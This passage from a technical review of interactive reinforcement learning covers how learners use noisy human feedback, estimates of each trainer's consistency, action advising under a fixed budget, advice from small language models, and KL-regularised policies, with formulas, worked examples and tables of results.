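That last case is a reason not to copy the rule that worked in Pac-Man. In Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, volunteers mostly praised in 125 training sessions and mostly punished in only 6. In another 93, they usually responded to both correct and incorrect moves. Paid online workers, who had no special link to dog training, used this balanced style in about 86% of sessions. Some people also changed style partway through, which the model doesn't allow for. A designer who can't infer a trainer's strategy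 would do better to ignore silence than to guess what it means.

In the same experiments, when people pressed a button, they chose the wrong one about 8.5% of the time in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in one of the online studies. This puts their consistency at roughly 0.92 to 0.97, far above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But the right direction for the dog was obvious, and people are likely to make more mistakes when the best move is hard to recognise.

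### Feedback on progress

Advise and SABL both assume that a label depends on the action and the right answer, not on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, each dog was scripted to walk straight through the forbidden squares, take a safe detour, or follow the best path. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

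The average rating was +9.8 for dogs that had behaved badly before, −18.3 for dogs that had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 for dogs that had followed the best path. People were judging whether the dog had improved. Advise would treat the praise for the formerly bad dogs as an accidental error, yet at least half of those dogs' trainers gave it.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner does on average:

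$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy π, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the long-run reward for following π from state $s$. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 and earns praise while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage falls to about −5 and it earns criticism once the learner nearly always takes the best one. By then the best action's advantage is close to 0, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

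Their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This update makes the action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum.

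COACH handles a rising standard better than Advise does. Advise at C = 0.8 turns the rat's ten "right" labels for staying near the chain into odds of a million to one. COACH, with a softmax policy over two actions and a learning rate of 0.5, raises the odds to only about 10 to 1, because praise has less effect on an action that is already likely. The rat still touches the chain occasionally, and three "right" labels for doing so are enough to make touching the more likely action.

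A drawback of COACH is that it has no consistency parameter C. Its learning rate determines how far one mistaken label moves the policy, and there is no rule for setting that rate from the trainer's reliability. COACH also learns from feedback alone, though MacGlashan and colleagues expect that it could be combined with reward.

The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier training. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. When many quick rewards had set a high value for standing still, a single later reward lowered the average, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers did all the training, so the study doesn't show how well COACH works for beginners. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests with simulated feedback showed that these algorithms'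 convergence depends critically on getting the kind of feedback they assume.

### Estimating each trainer's consistency

Yamagata and colleagues kept the model of feedback in Advise but dropped the assumption that the learner knows C in advance. They also allowed several trainers, each with a separate consistency $C_n$ and net label count $\Delta_n$. If the trainers make their mistakes independently, their policies multiply:

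$$\pi_F(a) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}\right)^{\Delta_n(a)}$$

The learner combines the trainers' labels in a weighted vote. Suppose a trainer with a consistency of 0.9 labels an action "right", while two trainers at 0.6 and one at 0.2 label it "wrong". The first label multiplies the action's odds by 9, and the two from the trainers at 0.6 each divide them by 1.5. The last trainer is wrong 80% of the time, so their "wrong" is evidence for the action and multiplies its odds by 4. The result is 16 to 1 in favour. If the learner had assumed a consistency of 0.8 for everyone, it would have counted one vote for and three against, and reached 16 to 1 against.

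The learner can't simply count a trainer's mistakes, because it doesn't know which actions are optimal. Yamagata and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing the hidden answers and re-estimating the unknown quantity from those guesses. For each state and action, the learner combines its reward policy with the labels to get the probability $P_1$ that the action is optimal, and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$ that it isn't. If the trainer has given $h^+$ "right" labels and $h^-$ "wrong" ones, the new estimate is

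$$\hat C_{s,a} = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

With eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, the estimate is 0.74 if the learner is 90% sure that the action is optimal, and 0.26 if it is 90% sure that it isn't. The learner recalculates $P_1$ with the new estimate and repeats.

It then moves its overall estimate for that trainer part of the way towards the result:

$$\hat C \leftarrow \hat C + \alpha\,(\hat C_{s,a} - \hat C)$$

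The step α is larger in states with many labels and large Q-values. Q-values start near zero, so their size roughly indicates how much experience the learner has there. The weight of older evidence shrinks by 2% at each update, so the estimate can follow a trainer who changes.

In the 5 × 5 Pac-Man game, eight simulated trainers had consistencies spread uniformly from 0.2 to 0.9. The learner's estimates of all eight converged towards the true values. It did better than both ordinary Q-learning and a learner that fixed Ĉ at 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, consistencies of 0.2 and 0.8 gave very similar results once the learner could estimate them.

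Labels from several trainers can provide much more information if each trainer's consistency is known. On average, a label from a trainer with known consistency C moves the log-odds towards the truth by (2C − 1) ln(C/(1 − C)). If the trainers' consistencies were 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, one label from each would move the log-odds by an average total of 4.3. With Ĉ fixed at 0.8 for all of them, the total would be only 1.1, because the trainers at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would cancel those at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

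However, the estimates depend on the reward. With two actions, a reliable trainer who prefers left and an inverted trainer who prefers right give exactly the same labels, so the learner can only tell them apart by using the reward. If a trainer recommends giving up reward now for more reward much later, the learner may judge the trainer unreliable, or even inverted, before it has seen the later reward, which is when it most needs the advice.

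Using several trainers also helped in *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022). When the trainers' average trustworthiness was 0.7, learners with several trainers reached about 90% of the best solution, while learners with a single trainer reached about 70%.

### Labels that cover similar states

Deep Policy Shaping, the neural-network method of Wei and colleagues for continuous states, allows for wrong labels during training. The standard training objective would teach the network to predict the labels, mistakes included. If $y$ is the network's probability that an action is optimal, the loss for a "right" label is instead

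$$-\ln\big(yC + (1-y)(1-C)\big)$$

Suppose C is 0.75 and three-quarters of the labels on an action in similar states are "right". The standard objective would train the network to output 0.75, but this one trains it to output 1, because a trainer with a consistency of 0.75 would give that mixture of labels to an optimal action. A single contrary label also produces a smaller loss. If the network gives an action a 1% chance of being optimal and the label is "right", the loss is 1.4, compared with 4.6 under the standard objective.

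The method averaged the outputs of several networks with a shared base, because such groups tend to be better at recognising unfamiliar states. With tuned settings and 75% correct labels, it earned 14% more reward than a combination of TAMER and deep Q-learning. With 60% correct labels it earned 4% less, though that difference was not significant. The simulated teacher's mistakes were random, but a network that applies labels to similar states would spread a systematic mistake to all of them.

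*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024), a later method, tries to find wrong labels and correct them. It first trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels. If 30% of the later labels are wrong, the system keeps the 70% that best fit the classifier's predictions and reverses some of those that fit worst. It then trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed labels. Learners succeeded on three simulated tasks with up to 40% of labels wrong. But the system has to be given the error rate, and the errors again came from independent random flips. With unlimited labels, a deep-network version of COACH could cope with the same 40% on a pole-balancing task without any filter, because random mistakes average out.

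### Mistakes that repeat

Real mistakes often don't average out. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher has the right answer reversed in 10% of states and, in every state, accidentally gives the opposite of the intended label one time in eight. The overall consistency is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, so a learner that checked a random sample of labels would correctly set Ĉ to 0.8.

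Now the teacher labels the same action "right" $n$ times in a row. The correct odds that it is optimal are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.875^n + 0.1 \times 0.125^n}{0.1 \times 0.875^n + 0.9 \times 0.125^n}$$

Advise calculates $4^n$.

| "Right" labels in a row | Odds in Advise | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9.0 |

Repeated labels can rule out slips but not a teacher's misunderstanding of the state, so the correct odds can never exceed 9 to 1. After ten labels Advise is almost certain, yet it is wrong one time in ten. This overconfidence also makes the prior too strong. If each trip shifts a robot's log-odds by 0.1, as in the background example, overturning the advice should take 22 trips, but with Advise it takes 139.

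More trainers don't help if they all share the misunderstanding. Estimating C doesn't help either, because someone who repeats a mistake looks consistent. Suppose a trainer has labelled an action "right" ten times and the learner's reward policy gives it a 60% chance of being optimal. The method of Yamagata and colleagues first estimates the trainer's consistency in that state as 0.6, and repeating the steps moves the estimate close to 1. If the chance were 40%, the estimate would move close to 0. Averaging over states makes these shifts less extreme, but it gives the learner one estimate for both the states the trainer understands and the states the trainer doesn't.

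For this reason, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that trust should depend on the state. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, built a filter called REPaIR on the same idea. For each labelled action, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that included it. It gives high trust to a "right" label on an action that has appeared in a high-reward episode, and to a "wrong" label on an action that has appeared only in low-reward episodes. The filter keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

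The researchers tested the filter on a simulated task of sorting objects into bins, where the feedback was always wrong in a fixed share of states. They compared policy shaping at C = 0.8 with the filter against ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99. The filtered version beat all ten when 40% of states had correct feedback, and five when 60% or 80% did. The second result is less impressive because five of the ten values were below 0.5, which made the learner reverse labels that were mostly correct.

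The filter can also reverse correct feedback. In the sorting task, a perfect episode earns 94 points, and placing an object and taking it out again lowers the total by only 2. If the recorded totals range from −110 to 94, feedback that correctly labels the wasted move "wrong" gets a trust of 0.01, and REPaIR changes it to "right". In a trial on a real robot arm, the feedback came from a camera, and the arm sometimes blocked its view of a cup. The filtered version had the highest average reward, but with five runs per method the differences were not significant.

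Designers can also reduce mistakes by asking teachers to suggest actions instead of judging the learner's. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had ten people judge a learner's actions and ten others suggest actions. Those who suggested actions were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and kept helping for longer.

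## Action advising: when to give advice and when to follow it

Even a teacher who always knows the right move has limited time and patience. Studies of *action advising* therefore give the teacher a fixed budget of suggestions and compare ways of using it. The teacher is usually a program that has already learned the task, so researchers can repeat the same lessons many times.

### Spending a fixed budget

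*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) set out the scheme that much later work builds on. A trained teacher watches a student begin learning the same task, and can tell it which action to take in at most $n$ states. The student takes the suggested action and updates its Q-values from the reward that follows, as if it had happened on a good action while exploring. The teacher and student need to share only a set of actions, so they can use different learning algorithms and state descriptions.

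The advice never directly changes the student's value estimates, so it is a much weaker prior than a bonus or a label count. A bad suggestion leads to one bad move, and the resulting reward makes the student less likely to repeat it. But a good suggestion also loses its effect unless the student tries the action again. Knox and Stone had found that high initial Q-values make a repeat less likely, so Torrey and Taylor started the values low.

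They compared four ways to spend the budget:

- **Early advising:** the teacher advises in the first $n$ states the student meets.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher advises only in states whose importance reaches a threshold $t$.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces its next action, and the teacher spends advice only if the state is important and the action differs from its own choice.
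- **Predictive advising:** the teacher does the same without the announcement, using a classifier trained on the student's recent moves to guess the next one.

The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst Q-values in it, according to the teacher:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action is worth about the same, the choice hardly matters and the teacher saves its advice. The formula can still overstate how much the student would gain from advice. With Q-values of 300, 290 and 50, the importance is 250, but a student about to take the second action would gain only 10 from a correction. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) trains a teacher by reinforcement learning. In one version of the method, the teacher's reward for giving advice is this smaller gap, the value of the advised action minus the value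 of the action the student announced.

Torrey and Taylor tested their heuristics on a full-sized Pac-Man maze and on mountain car. The budget was 1,000 suggestions for Pac-Man, about half the moves in one well-played game, and 100 for mountain car. In Pac-Man, random play earned 250 points. Agents that described the state with 16 simple features eventually averaged about 2,600, and agents that used 7 features designed with more care reached 3,800.

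When teacher and student both used the 16 features, all four heuristics made learning significantly faster. Importance advising beat early advising, and mistake correcting and predictive advising both beat importance advising. With the 7 features, early advising made no significant difference, but the other three still helped. Predictive advising depended on how well the teacher could guess the student's moves. The teacher guessed 79% to 86% correctly in most Pac-Man pairings but only 44% to 59% in mountain car, where predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

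The comparison somewhat favours the three heuristics that use a threshold. The researchers tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best one, while early advising had nothing to tune. Someone teaching a new task would have to guess the threshold.

### Good players and good teachers

A teacher can help a student that ends up better than it. Teachers with the 16 features sped up the learning of students with the 7 better features when the teachers used mistake correcting or predictive advising, and the students later outperformed them. No teacher in these experiments slowed its student down.

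Fachantidis and colleagues found that the best player could be a worse teacher than a weaker one. They trained six Pac-Man teachers that differed mainly in how much they valued future reward, and had each give a suggestion every four steps until it had given 1,000. The best player averaged 3,634 points when playing alone. The two most helpful teachers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493, the second of which was the lowest average of the six. Their scores were the steadiest, with a standard deviation of 28% of the mean, compared with 33% to 48% for the others.

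Advice can hurt a student partly because a teacher's Q-values estimate how well an action will turn out if the teacher keeps playing. A skilled teacher may recommend a narrow passage between two ghosts because it can get out again. A student that follows this one suggestion and then plays on its own may be caught. In one pairing, where teacher and student both heavily discounted future reward, the student did significantly worse with advice than with no teacher.

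The evidence that a teacher's steadiness matters more than its skill is weak. In a follow-up with 30 teachers trained in the same way, the student's score correlated at −0.3 with the teacher's relative variability and at 0.3 with the teacher's average score. These correlations are about equally strong, though the first was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed.

### Who decides when to ask

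In Torrey and Taylor's scheme, the teacher has to watch every move until the advice budget runs out. Amir, Kamar and colleagues measured this workload in Pac-Man in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*. After 200 games of teaching, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes scored 3,056, compared with 2,688 for the next best method, but the teacher had to examine about 72,400 states. When students chose when to ask for advice, the teacher examined at most 6,400 states, but the students learned more slowly.

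Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The student asks for attention when it judges from its own Q-values that a state is important, and the teacher decides whether to give advice. Students learned as well as when the teacher watched constantly, and the teacher examined about 11% fewer states, even though advising lasted 50 games longer. The reduction was much larger, about 92,000 states, when the students had already played 300 games alone and could better recognise important states.

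Students that requested attention when their Q-values were close together did worse than students that requested it at random. Close Q-values may mean that the student doesn't know which action is best, but they may also mean that the choice doesn't matter. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) instead had the student estimate its *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of its uncertainty that more experience would remove, and ask for advice when this was high. In a grid world and the Atari game Pong, this worked better than importance advising, advice at random moments or no advice.

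### Using the same advice again

A suggestion that the student follows once may teach it little, especially if chance spoils the result. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, let the student store each suggestion and repeat it when it returns to the same state. In one version, the probability of repeating a suggestion that the student has already reused $m$ times is

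$$P_{\text{reuse}} = \rho^m$$

This falls below one half after 4 uses when ρ is 0.8 and after 69 uses when ρ is 0.99. Zhu and colleagues added the rule to an existing system in which students ask for advice less often in familiar states. The table gives averages over all of training. In the soccer and predator tasks, several agents learned at once and advised each other.

| Method | Mario (reward) | Soccer (goals scored) | Predators (steps to catch prey) |
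|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,286 | 59.9% | 388 |
| Advice used once | 1,239 | 61.9% | 371 |
| Reuse, ρ = 0.8 | 1,511 | 64.0% | not tested |
| Reuse, ρ = 0.9 | 1,520 | not tested | 324 |
| Reuse, ρ = 0.99 | 1,418 | 56.2% | 313 |
| Reuse, ρ = 0.999 | not tested | not tested | 365 |

Reuse helped in all three tasks, but the best ρ differed between them. In soccer, players did worse with a value of 0.99 than with no advice, probably because they kept repeating suggestions from teammates who were still beginners. A trained teacher can cause a milder form of this problem. Castagna (2025) points out in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that advice that helped at first can later override better actions the student has learned.

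### Switching policies or multiplying them

A teacher with a complete policy can offer an action in every state, so the learner needs a rule for choosing between the teacher's policy and its own. In Fernández and Veloso's *probabilistic policy reuse* (2006), the teacher is an old policy, which the learner follows with probability ψ at each step. Otherwise it uses its own policy, with some exploration. ψ starts high in every episode and shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If it starts at 1 and the factor is 0.95, the old policy is more likely to choose the action for the first 14 steps, and the learner's own policy is more likely to choose after that.

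The same method can choose among several old policies and the learner's own new one. The learner records the average reward $W_j$ it has earned in episodes that used policy $j$, and picks a policy for the next episode with probability proportional to $e^{W_j/\tau}$. Suppose two teachers' policies have averaged 10 and 6, the learner's own has averaged 2, and the temperature $\tau$ is 2. The learner then picks them with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As its own policy improves, it picks the teachers' policies less often.

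Switching between two policies at random, as control sharing also does, has different effects from multiplying them, as Advise does. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left, straight on or right. Its own policy favours left and nearly rules out right, while the teacher's favours right and nearly rules out left. Straight on is a good second choice under both. Later, after more experience, the robot's policy puts almost all its probability on left. The switching rows in the table use ψ = 0.5.

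| Policy | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Robot, early | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Switching, early | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Multiplying, early | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Robot, later | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Switching, later | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Multiplying, later | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Early on, multiplying favors the action to which both policies give a reasonable probability, whereas switching has a 56% chance of picking an action that one of them nearly rules out. Later, the switching robot still turns right 28% of the time, despite its evidence against doing so, because only the schedule for ψ can reduce the teacher's influence. The decaying weight ξ of Behboudian and colleagues has the same limitation. With multiplying, the evidence can outweigh the teacher's advice, but this method is less safe if the teacher is certain and wrong.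 If the teacher gave left a probability of zero, the multiplying robot would never go left, while the switching robot would still do so about half the time.

Another approach is to compare confidence. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, have the learner keep a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the value of each action. It considers following a suggestion $a$ only if

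$$L(s,a) \ge \max_b U(s,b) - \epsilon$$

where ε is a tolerance. The suggestion must therefore be nearly as good as any alternative, even on a pessimistic estimate. Suppose ε is 3, the suggested action's value lies between 2 and 7, and the highest upper bound is 8. The learner rejects the suggestion, because 2 is less than 5. If experience narrows the range to between 5 and 6 and lowers the highest bound to 7, it accepts. The rule is thus strictest early in learning, when advice could help most. When the researchers corrupted half of the suggestions on two grid tasks, the learner still accepted about 47% of the corrupted ones, and it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Turning the rule off slightly increased the reward.

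### Instructions that persist

Someone directing a robot aloud would rather say "right" once than repeat it at every step. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) designed a learner that treats an instruction like a push on a moving object. The learner moves in the advised direction for $S$ steps, then returns to Bayesian Q-learning. It also stores the instruction for every state it passes through during those steps and follows it on later visits, until the person says something different. To set $S$, the designer multiplies the desired time between instructions, typically 2 to 8 seconds, by the number of steps per second.

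In a simulated rescue from a radiation leak, with $S$ at 5, the learner needed only two instructions, "down" and "right", to take the shortest route from the first episode. Without persistence it would have needed ten instructions. But persistence can also make a learner follow advice where it no longer fits. When a program gave advice at random on 20% of steps, learners with $S$ at 5 did better at first than learners with $S$ at 1, but worse later. They had carried instructions into squares next to walls and kept walking into the walls, which a person would have seen and corrected.

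Krening and Feigh then had 24 people without machine-learning expertise train both this learner and one that used policy shaping. The participants found the Newtonian learner less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, with about the same amount of input. But the learners also differed in the kind of input they took. The Newtonian learner had to recognise four words, while the policy-shaping learner had to judge whether free speech such as "You're wasting time" was positive or negative, and errors in that judgement could also have frustrated people.

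The stored instructions have unlimited prior strength, since no amount of reward will overturn them. Krening and Feigh defend this by arguing that people want the task done their own way, even if it earns less reward. They had also found that people got frustrated when the learner followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to ignore them. Random switching has this drawback when the teacher is a person, but complete obedience leaves that person to correct all the errors.

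### Bad teachers and a misleading preference

*Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) tested how inaccurate teachers affect a student that always follows their advice. The student had to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, and the goal moved every ten episodes. Five teachers each specialised in one goal position, and the student consulted the specialist for the current goal. The teacher was available with probability ρ, and its advice was correct with probability ω. When the advice was incorrect, the teacher recommended the worst action.

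The student reached the goal in 18% of episodes without teachers and in 85% with teachers who were always available and always correct. When availability and accuracy were both 0.6, it succeeded in 52% of episodes, and when both were 0.2, it did no better than without teachers. Mesto and Cruz conclude that both must be at least 0.6, but offer only tentative explanations for this threshold.

A simple calculation can estimate how accurate advice must be to help. On an open grid, a correct move usually brings the student one square closer to the goal, and the worst move takes it one square further away. If the teacher recommends a correct move with probability ω and the worst move otherwise, a student that always receives advice and must follow it advances by an average of 2ω − 1 squares per move. This average is 0.2 at an accuracy of 0.6, zero at 0.5, and negative below 0.5. The researchers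 tested 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between, so the threshold may well be near 0.5. It would be different if the student could ignore advice or the teacher's mistakes were less harmful.

In Mesto and Cruz's second experiment, students came to "prefer low-reward advisors", as the paper's subtitle puts it. Five teachers had learned to reach the same goal under different reward schemes. One had received 100 points for the goal and lost 0.1 per step, while the most conservative had received 5 and lost 0.05 per step. Students chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49%. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as an emergent preference for consistency over high reward, and suggest that it might make robots safer.

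A less interesting explanation is that the student always picked the teacher with the highest *total* reward so far. Suppose one teacher has averaged 1 point over 100 consultations and another has averaged 10 points over 5. The totals are 100 and 50, so the student stays with the first, whose lead keeps growing. Fernández and Veloso's method avoids this by comparing averages and continuing to try the alternatives.

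Mesto and Cruz acknowledge that an early lead tends to grow, and say that teachers with small step penalties are likely to gain one. But students rarely chose another teacher whose penalty was only 0.01 and whose goal reward was twice that of the conservative one. The teachers had trained from different starting positions and with different amounts of exploration, so the favourite may simply have given better directions. The experiment is better evidence against ranking teachers by total reward than for caution in learners.

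### Buying a language model's advice

Language models can suggest an action in almost any situation, but each call costs time and money, and the answer may be wrong. Shihab and colleagues' learner estimates what an answer would be worth before paying for it. It predicts the possible answers, including unusable ones, works out what it would do after each, and compares the expected result with not asking. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted gain, β a safety margin for errors in that prediction and $c$ the price of a call, it asks only when

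$$\hat\Delta - \beta \ge c$$

Suppose the learner expects the model to return the action the learner would take anyway with probability 0.7, an action worth 0.05 more with probability 0.2, and nothing usable with probability 0.1. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With a margin of 0.003, calling the model is worthwhile if the penalty for the call is at most 0.007.

The researchers tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. The advisers were two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each of 20 runs lasted 60 episodes, with at most 60 calls per episode. These are the results with the smaller model on a task of going to an object:

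| When the learner asks | Average return | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When predicted gain exceeds the price | 0.117 | 139 |
| The same, with a safety margin | 0.122 | 75 |

A learner that always asked the model for advice did worse than one that never asked, because the model's poor suggestions kept overriding the learner's improving policy. Both models tested as advisers are small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might not do this damage. Asking only when uncertain was no better than never asking, since the learner was uncertain almost everywhere. The version with a safety margin gained 0.029 ± 0.016 over never asking, and the larger model gave nearly the same result. Raising the penalty for asking reduced the calls from about 4 per episode to none.

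On a second task, the learner still made about 60 calls but gained nothing from them. The advantage on the first task also shrank with longer training and was no longer significant after 500 episodes.

To check whether the learner was choosing good moments to ask, Shihab and colleagues also gave other learners the same number of calls, placed either at random or as early as possible. The predictive rule beat random placement only with the smaller model on the first task, and it never significantly beat early placement. The benefit therefore seems to come from making a few calls near the start, which is close to Torrey and Taylor's simplest heuristic.

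Poor predictions probably explain much of this. When the predicted gain was positive, the margin covered the error only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. The mathematical guarantee required a margin of about 2.14, far more than any call could gain, so a learner that used it never asked. On a small artificial task where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each call, the rule achieved 47% of the improvement possible with perfect advice, using 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for a learner that always asked.

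## A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Most of the methods so far need a rule for when to stop following the advice. *KL-regularised reinforcement learning* instead penalises the learner for departing from it. The designer turns the advice into a reference policy, and the learner maximises its reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from that policy. The learner can still take an action the reference policy disfavours if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

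### The best policy under a penalty

In a single state with known Q-values, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is a standard result, and Yifan Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states it in a form that makes the reason easy to see. Define a new policy by multiplying the reference by an exponential of the Q-values and dividing by the total, $Z$:

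$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\beta}$$

Writing out the divergence and substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

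Suppose the reference policy goes left 20% of the time and right 80%, and the reward is 2 for left and 1 for right. The best policy goes left 23% of the time if β is 5, 40% if β is 1, and 65% if β is 0.5.

When Advise is added to a softmax Q-learner, the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $\pi_F(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. This is the same formula, with the feedback policy $\pi_F$ as the reference and the temperature $\tau$ as the coefficient $\beta$, so the two methods choose actions identically when given the same Q-values.

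### Where the two methods differ

The methods differ in how they learn the Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning updates towards the best action in the next state, even if the advice leads the learner to take a different one. If the learner keeps trying every action, it ends up with the same Q-values as it would without advice. Policy shaping therefore changes only how the learner acts during training, so a designer can remove the advice at the end and keep an optimal policy.

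A permanent penalty changes the Q-values too. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the formula for $\pi^*$ still holds in tasks with many steps if each Q-value includes the penalties the learner will pay later. The value of arriving in a state is then β ln Z instead of the highest Q-value there. A reference that gives bad advice in one state lowers that state's value, which affects choices in every state that leads to it.

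*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters with an example. A learner can stop and collect 1 point, or move on to a second state where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. Bad advice forces it to take the losing action. Q-learning still values moving on at 10, because it assumes the best action will follow, so the learner keeps moving on and losing 10 points. Sarsa updates towards the value of the action the learner actually takes next, so it values moving on at −10 and learns to stop.

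A KL penalty has the same effect as Sarsa here. If the reference favours the losing action by 99 to 1 and β is 10, the value of the second state is 10 ln(0.01e + 0.99/e) ≈ −9.4, so the penalised learner stops and collects its point. The Q-learner at a temperature of 10 moves on, then takes the losing action 93% of the time. If a designer means to remove the advice after training, the Q-learner's values are more useful, because the second state is worth 10 without the advice. Only the penalised learner's values account for the advice if it is permanent.

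### Converting β into labels

Under a penalty, the learner prefers action $a$ to action $b$ when

$$Q(a) - Q(b) > \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

If the reference policy favours one action over another by 99 to 1, the learner prefers the second only if it is worth at least 4.6β more. In Advise, each net label adds ln(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds, which is 1.39 when the trainer's consistency C is 0.8. The 99-to-1 preference is therefore as strong as 4.6/1.39 ≈ 3.3 net labels from that trainer. The table gives the conversion for other cases.

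| Odds in the reference | Net labels at C = 0.55 | Net labels at C = 0.8 | Net labels at C = 0.95 | Q-gap at β = 0.1 | Q-gap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 99 to 1 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 45.9 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 68.8 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 1.38 | 13.8 |

Unlike the number of labels, the Q-gap depends on the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β alone, the reference becomes ten times easier to overturn. A person could also measure C by checking a sample of labels. Checking the adviser can't determine the correct value of β, because β is an exchange rate between log-odds and reward.

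Overestimating the consistency instead corresponds to sharpening the reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) studies policies of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and an exponent α above 1 exaggerates the differences between the reference's probabilities. A feedback policy computed with Ĉ = 0.95 when the true consistency is 0.8 is the correct policy raised to the power 2.94/1.39 ≈ 2.1.

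Doubling either α or β doubles the Q-gap needed to overturn the reference. But doubling β also halves the effect of every difference in reward, which leaves the final policy more random. At any Q-gap, the log-odds with β doubled are exactly half those with α doubled.

### Advice inside policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as COACH does, instead of deriving them from Q-values. The basic method makes an action more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it. The method assumes that each action came from the policy being adjusted, so a designer can't simply override some of the learner's choices. Plisnier and colleagues found that even PPO, a more robust policy-gradient algorithm, diverged when they overrode the learner's actions.

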